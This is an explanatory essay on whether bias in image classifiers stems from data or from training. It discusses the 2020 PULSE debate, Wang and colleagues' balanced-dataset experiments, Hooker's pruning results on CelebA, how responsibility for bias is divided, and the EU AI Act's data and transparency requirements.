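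Whether a lower average accuracy is a loss depends on where people will use the classifier. If blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men were equally common, the standard network in *Just Train Twice* would be right 82.7% of the time, while a network with a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% would be right at least 88.9% of the time. In a population like CelebA's, the standard network makes fewer mistakes overall. Developers often don't know the population in advance, and the corrections that Yang and colleagues tested did not reliably keep chest X-ray models fair at new hospitals.

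## Is the bias a data problem or a training problem?

On CelebA, discarding most of the images raises accuracy on blond men about as much as changing the loss does. A successful fix therefore doesn't show whether the bias came from the images or the training. Researchers argued publicly about this question in June 2020, though the system they were discussing was not a classifier.

### The PULSE exchange

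PULSE, developed at Duke University, takes a low-resolution photograph of a face and generates a sharp face that matches it when shrunk to the same resolution. Many sharp faces can match the same photograph, and PULSE returns a realistic one. It generated a white man's face from a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama.

In *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (The Gradient, 2020), Andrey Kurenkov collected the exchange that followed. LeCun blamed the training photographs, which he said mainly showed white people. He wrote that the same system, trained on a dataset from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, replied: "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She had recently argued, in a tutorial that Khari Johnson quoted in VentureBeat, that fairness depends on society as well as on datasets and mathematics.

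Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is (… and what it is not)* (2021) gives an example of bias with a cause outside the model. Judges in Kentucky overrode a tool's recommendation to grant bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Neither better training data nor a better loss function would have changed that.

LeCun then clarified that he had meant only PULSE. He listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. But he still considered data the main cause, because modern networks learn their features from raw inputs instead of using hand-designed ones. He wrote that the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category appears during training. This changes only how often training samples each image, so it's not obvious that it counts as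 a change to the data.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher, answered that the loss matters too. He suggested that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white with a squared-error loss, while more people might look Black with an absolute-error loss. A small calculation supports his general point but not the direction he proposed. Suppose 70% of the faces that fit a blurred photograph have light skin, coded 1, and 30% have dark skin, coded 0. The single answer with the lowest squared error is the mean, 0.7, while the one with the lowest absolute error is the median, 1, which favours the majority more.

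PULSE does not predict classes, so the episode is not direct evidence about shortcuts. The two claims are still useful because each changes only one factor. LeCun imagined the same system with different data, and El Mhamdi imagined the same data with a different loss, so both could be right.

### The case for the data

Nothing in gradient descent or the average loss refers to men or women. If the images of two groups did not differ in any way that mattered to the task, a classifier could favour one group only by chance. A consistent gap therefore requires some difference in the data, whether in the labels, the number of images or their difficulty. Removing the difference often reduces the bias. Hall and colleagues found no bias amplification when group and label were not linked, and Brown and colleagues almost eliminated the age effect in their effusion models by balancing the patients' ages.

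The gaps that Bell and Sagun found between balanced groups look like evidence against this view. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, offer a reply: balancing covers only the features that somebody has labelled. Their example is a dataset with equal numbers of men and women cooking, in which children often appear in cooking scenes and more often with women. Here it is with invented numbers:

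| | Pictures | Pictures with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 100 | 60 |
| Women not cooking | 100 | 30 |
| Men cooking | 100 | 40 |
| Men not cooking | 100 | 10 |

Gender does not predict cooking in these pictures, but the presence of children does. A network that predicts "cooking" whenever a picture includes a child labels 90 women and 50 men as cooking. It misses 40 women and 60 men who are cooking. Its accuracy is 65% for both genders, so neither the gender counts in the data nor a comparison of accuracy would reveal the problem.

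Wang and colleagues looked for such effects in two collections of photographs, one labelled with objects (COCO) and the other with activities (imSitu). They trained one network, which they call an attacker, to guess a person's gender from the labels alone, and a second attacker to guess it from the predictions of a network trained to label the photographs. Random guessing would be right half the time. On the original COCO data, the first attacker was right 67.7% of the time. After Wang and colleagues discarded photographs until men and women appeared about equally often with every object, the first attacker's accuracy fell to 53.2%, but the second attacker was still right 63.2% of the time.

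A network that makes mistakes reveals less, so a fair comparison has to allow for accuracy. Wang and colleagues randomly changed labels until they were as inaccurate as the network's predictions, and defined amplification as the difference

Δ = (gender guessed from predictions) − (gender guessed from equally inaccurate labels)

Balancing the data did not reduce Δ. For objects, Δ was 9.9 points with the original data and 10.4 with the balanced data. For activities, it was 20.5 and 21.6.

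However, the comparison is flawed because the attackers received raw scores from the network but only yes-or-no values for the labels. Raw scores carry more information, so Δ could be positive even for a network that amplifies nothing. Being able to guess gender from a network's scores also doesn't show that the network makes more mistakes on one gender. The results are compatible with hidden correlations, but they don't identify children or any other feature as the cause.

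If hidden correlations are responsible for the gap, the data are still its cause, but they become much harder to fix. Balancing just ten yes-or-no features against one another means covering 1,024 combinations, and the 6,156 photographs in the balanced object set would provide only about six for each. *Bias in the Machine?*, a more recent position paper, argues that repairing data requires knowing in advance which attributes lead to harm and having complete, reliable labels for them. Developers rarely have either. The paper concludes that no purely technical measure can guarantee fairness, which is close to Gebru's position.

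### The case for the training

The argument that every gap needs a difference in the data applies equally to every training method, so it can't explain why two methods produce different gaps from the same images. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, made this point central to her case against LeCun's view. In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), she argues that a model does not merely reflect the bias in its data, and that some design choices do less harm than others. FinRegLab's summary of the paper mentions two such choices, how long to train and whether to use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. Both can change accuracy for groups with few examples.

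Hooker's own experiments concern compression, which makes a network small enough for devices such as phones. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks on the blond-hair task. They pruned some of the networks, gradually removing the smallest weights during training, but kept the images, labels and number of training steps the same. Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the extra mistakes were not spread evenly. The middle column below gives the full network's error rates adjusted by the relative changes they report.

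| Mistake | Full network | 95% of weights removed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | +50% |
| Non-blond women called blond | 4.12% | 4.38% | +6% |
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | +8% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% | +40% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first two rows, where the relative increase is about eight times as large for men as for women. They link this difference to the rarity of blond men in the training images. But the men in the first row are not blond, and non-blond men make up 41% of the images. The increase is also less than half a percentage point.

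Accuracy fell most for blond women, in percentage points. If the test images had the same proportions as the training set, blond women would account for about three quarters of the additional mistakes. So compression seems to have hurt people with the rare label more than people of the rarer gender. Its effect on fairness depends on the measure. The accuracy gap between men and women widened from 4.8 to about 6.0 points, while the difference in how often the network missed blond men and blond women narrowed from 43.6 to 41.1 points. The error rate also rose more for older men than for younger men, by 49% compared with 8%.

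Milder compression had much smaller effects. Removing half the weights, or storing each weight in 8 bits, changed average accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. But removing half the weights still changed the most common answer among 30 networks for 638 images, and 8-bit storage changed it for just over 400.

Training length can matter too. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), which also used CelebA, trained its networks for a relatively long time because this gave higher accuracy and less bias.

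LeCun wrote that choosing between a simple linear model and a convolutional network won't make a system intrinsically biased towards certain types of people. He was right in the narrow sense that no architecture refers to types of people. Pruning doesn't either, but it changed which people a network misclassified. However, the unpruned network already missed 63% of blond men, so pruning added little to the worst failure.

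### Changing one thing at a time

In the exchange with LeCun that The Gradient records, the researcher Maxim Raginsky described learning as an interaction of architecture, data, training algorithm and loss, and asked why people forget this when they discuss bias. Bell and Sagun's results on difficulty fit his description, because the same group can be hard for one network and easier for another.

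Testing for an interaction requires varying the data and the training separately and then together, which Wang and colleagues' experiments allow. They balanced the data and also tried adversarial training, which pushes the classifier to discard information about gender and works much like the gradient reversal that Brown and colleagues used for age. The table shows how often an attacker could guess gender from the predictions.

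| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, original data | 70.46% | 64.92% |
| Objects, balanced data | 63.22% | 54.91% |
| Activities, original data | 76.93% | 62.65% |
| Activities, balanced data | 74.83% | 57.49% |

Within each task, the rows of the table show the effect of changing the training while the data stay fixed, and the columns show the effect of changing the data while the training stays fixed. For objects, balancing the data alone lowers the figure by 7.2 points and adversarial training alone lowers it by 5.5. For activities, the same changes lower it by 2.1 and 14.3 points. Someone who studied only objects would conclude that the data mattered a little more, but would conclude from activities alone that the training mattered much more.

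The balanced sets were also smaller. For objects, the training set shrank from 22,826 photographs to 6,156, and the network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 53.8 to 42.9. Part of the apparent benefit of balancing may come from this decline, because a worse network's predictions contain less information of any kind. The published tables don't include an unbalanced set of the same size, so they can't separate the effect of balancing from the effect of a worse network.

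The results differ when measured with Δ, which allows for accuracy. Balancing the object data raises Δ by 0.4 points under standard training but lowers it by 2.1 under adversarial training. The same reversal appears for activities (up 1.2, down 2.0). These differences are small, and Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for the adversarial results, so the reversal may not be real. If the reversal is real, whether balancing the data raises or lowers Δ depends on the training method.

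Studies of error rates give firmer evidence that the effect of changing the training depends on the data, and that the effect of changing the data depends on the training. In Brown and colleagues' effusion experiment, models that encoded age more strongly were less fair only when the data linked age to the disease. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, weak regularisation without early stopping hurt reweighting far more than it hurt subsampling.

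### Why the blame does not add up

It is tempting to ask what percentage of a gap comes from the data. Let g(D, T) be the size of the problem with data D and training T. The interaction is

I = g(original, standard) − g(balanced, standard) − g(original, adversarial) + g(balanced, adversarial)

If I is zero, each change has the same effect whether or not the other has been made, so each can be given a fixed percentage of the total reduction. For objects, I is −2.8. The separate effects of the two changes add up to a reduction of 12.8 points, but the figure fell by 15.6 points when Wang and colleagues made both. The extra 2.8 points cannot be credited to either change alone. The data change therefore accounts for 47% of the total reduction if it is made first and 64% if it is made last. For activities, the shares are 11% and 27%.

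In the opposite case, either repair alone would remove an entire gap of, say, 20 points, so the two "shares" would add up to 200%. The max-margin result is roughly like this, because the shortcut survives only when conflicting examples are scarce and training also favours large margins.

One could average over the two orders, a convention game theorists use to divide the profits of a joint venture. That would assign 8.6 of the 15.6 points for objects to the data and 6.9 to the training. But these shares depend on which alternatives the researchers tried. A better training method would increase training's share, even though the original classifier had not changed. Developers can use the comparison to see what a particular change would achieve in a particular system, which is usually more useful than a percentage.

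### Costs and responsibility

Finding the cause of a gap doesn't reveal the easiest way to close it. Hooker argues that changing a model's design can be less of a burden than collecting comprehensive data. Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues (2021), in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning*, agree that a perfectly balanced dataset often can't be obtained, because data about people reflect existing inequalities. They work in Argentina and depend on public medical datasets, which reflect the places where they were collected. They therefore want local datasets as well as better algorithms.

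An easy fix in training doesn't prove that training caused the bias. Careful tuning alone greatly improved standard training on CelebA, but gender would not have been a useful cue for hair color if blond hair had been equally common among men and women in the data. Most training fixes also need group labels, at least for choosing the settings.

Responsibility is a separate question, and people sometimes avoid it by pointing to the cause of the bias. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* reports interviews with people who build, study and use medical AI. Some developers and entrepreneurs accepted that bias was a problem but said it was unintentional and that they had no obligation to correct it. One said, "we're using the data we can get". In the 2020 exchange, the computer scientist Charles Isbell warned that blaming data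 would take responsibility away from the designers of algorithms.

Even if a gap came entirely from the data, someone chose those data and decided the model was good enough to use. Nieto and colleagues note that people make decisions at every stage, from selecting the dataset to monitoring the finished system. LeCun suggested that bias was more a concern for engineers than for researchers, because a deployed product does more damage than an academic paper. Others objected that engineers get their methods from researchers, so researchers should at least report how biased those methods are.

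### What audits can find and what EU law requires

Before anyone trains a model, auditors can count the groups in a dataset, look for links between group and label, and check the labels. They can't tell from the dataset how difficult a group will be for a particular network or which people pruning will affect. An audit of the model measures both directly, but by itself it can't identify their cause. Errors in the test labels also carry over into the audit, which is a serious problem for the tweets in African American English that annotators wrongly called offensive. Because compression can shift errors between groups, auditors should test the compressed version that people will use.

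When group labels are missing, Hooker and colleagues suggest examining the images on which compressed and full networks disagree. The full networks classified these images correctly only about half the time, and a disproportionate number had attributes that were rare in the training set. An expert still has to judge whether the disagreements are signs of unfairness or of something else, such as bad lighting.

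The European Union's AI Act addresses bias mostly through requirements for data. Recital 67 presents high-quality data as a way to keep a system from becoming a source of discrimination. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

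Article 10 does not require groups of equal size or equal error rates. A representative dataset can still contain a shortcut. If blond hair is much rarer among a country's men than among its women, a representative sample will link gender to hair colour, just as CelebA does. The article lists "relevant design choices" among practices for managing datasets, so it is doubtful whether the phrase covers a choice such as pruning.

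As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies can follow to show compliance were late. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the AI Act. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

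The 2026 regulation also added Article 4a, which already applies. It lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be sufficient. They must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. The article extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, without obliging them to look for bias. This removes one legal obstacle to measuring accuracy by group, but it does not ensure that the necessary data exist.

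Article 13, on transparency, comes closer to requiring a model audit. It requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the organisations that use them, "when appropriate", how well the systems perform for specific groups of people. That duty follows the same timetable as Article 10.
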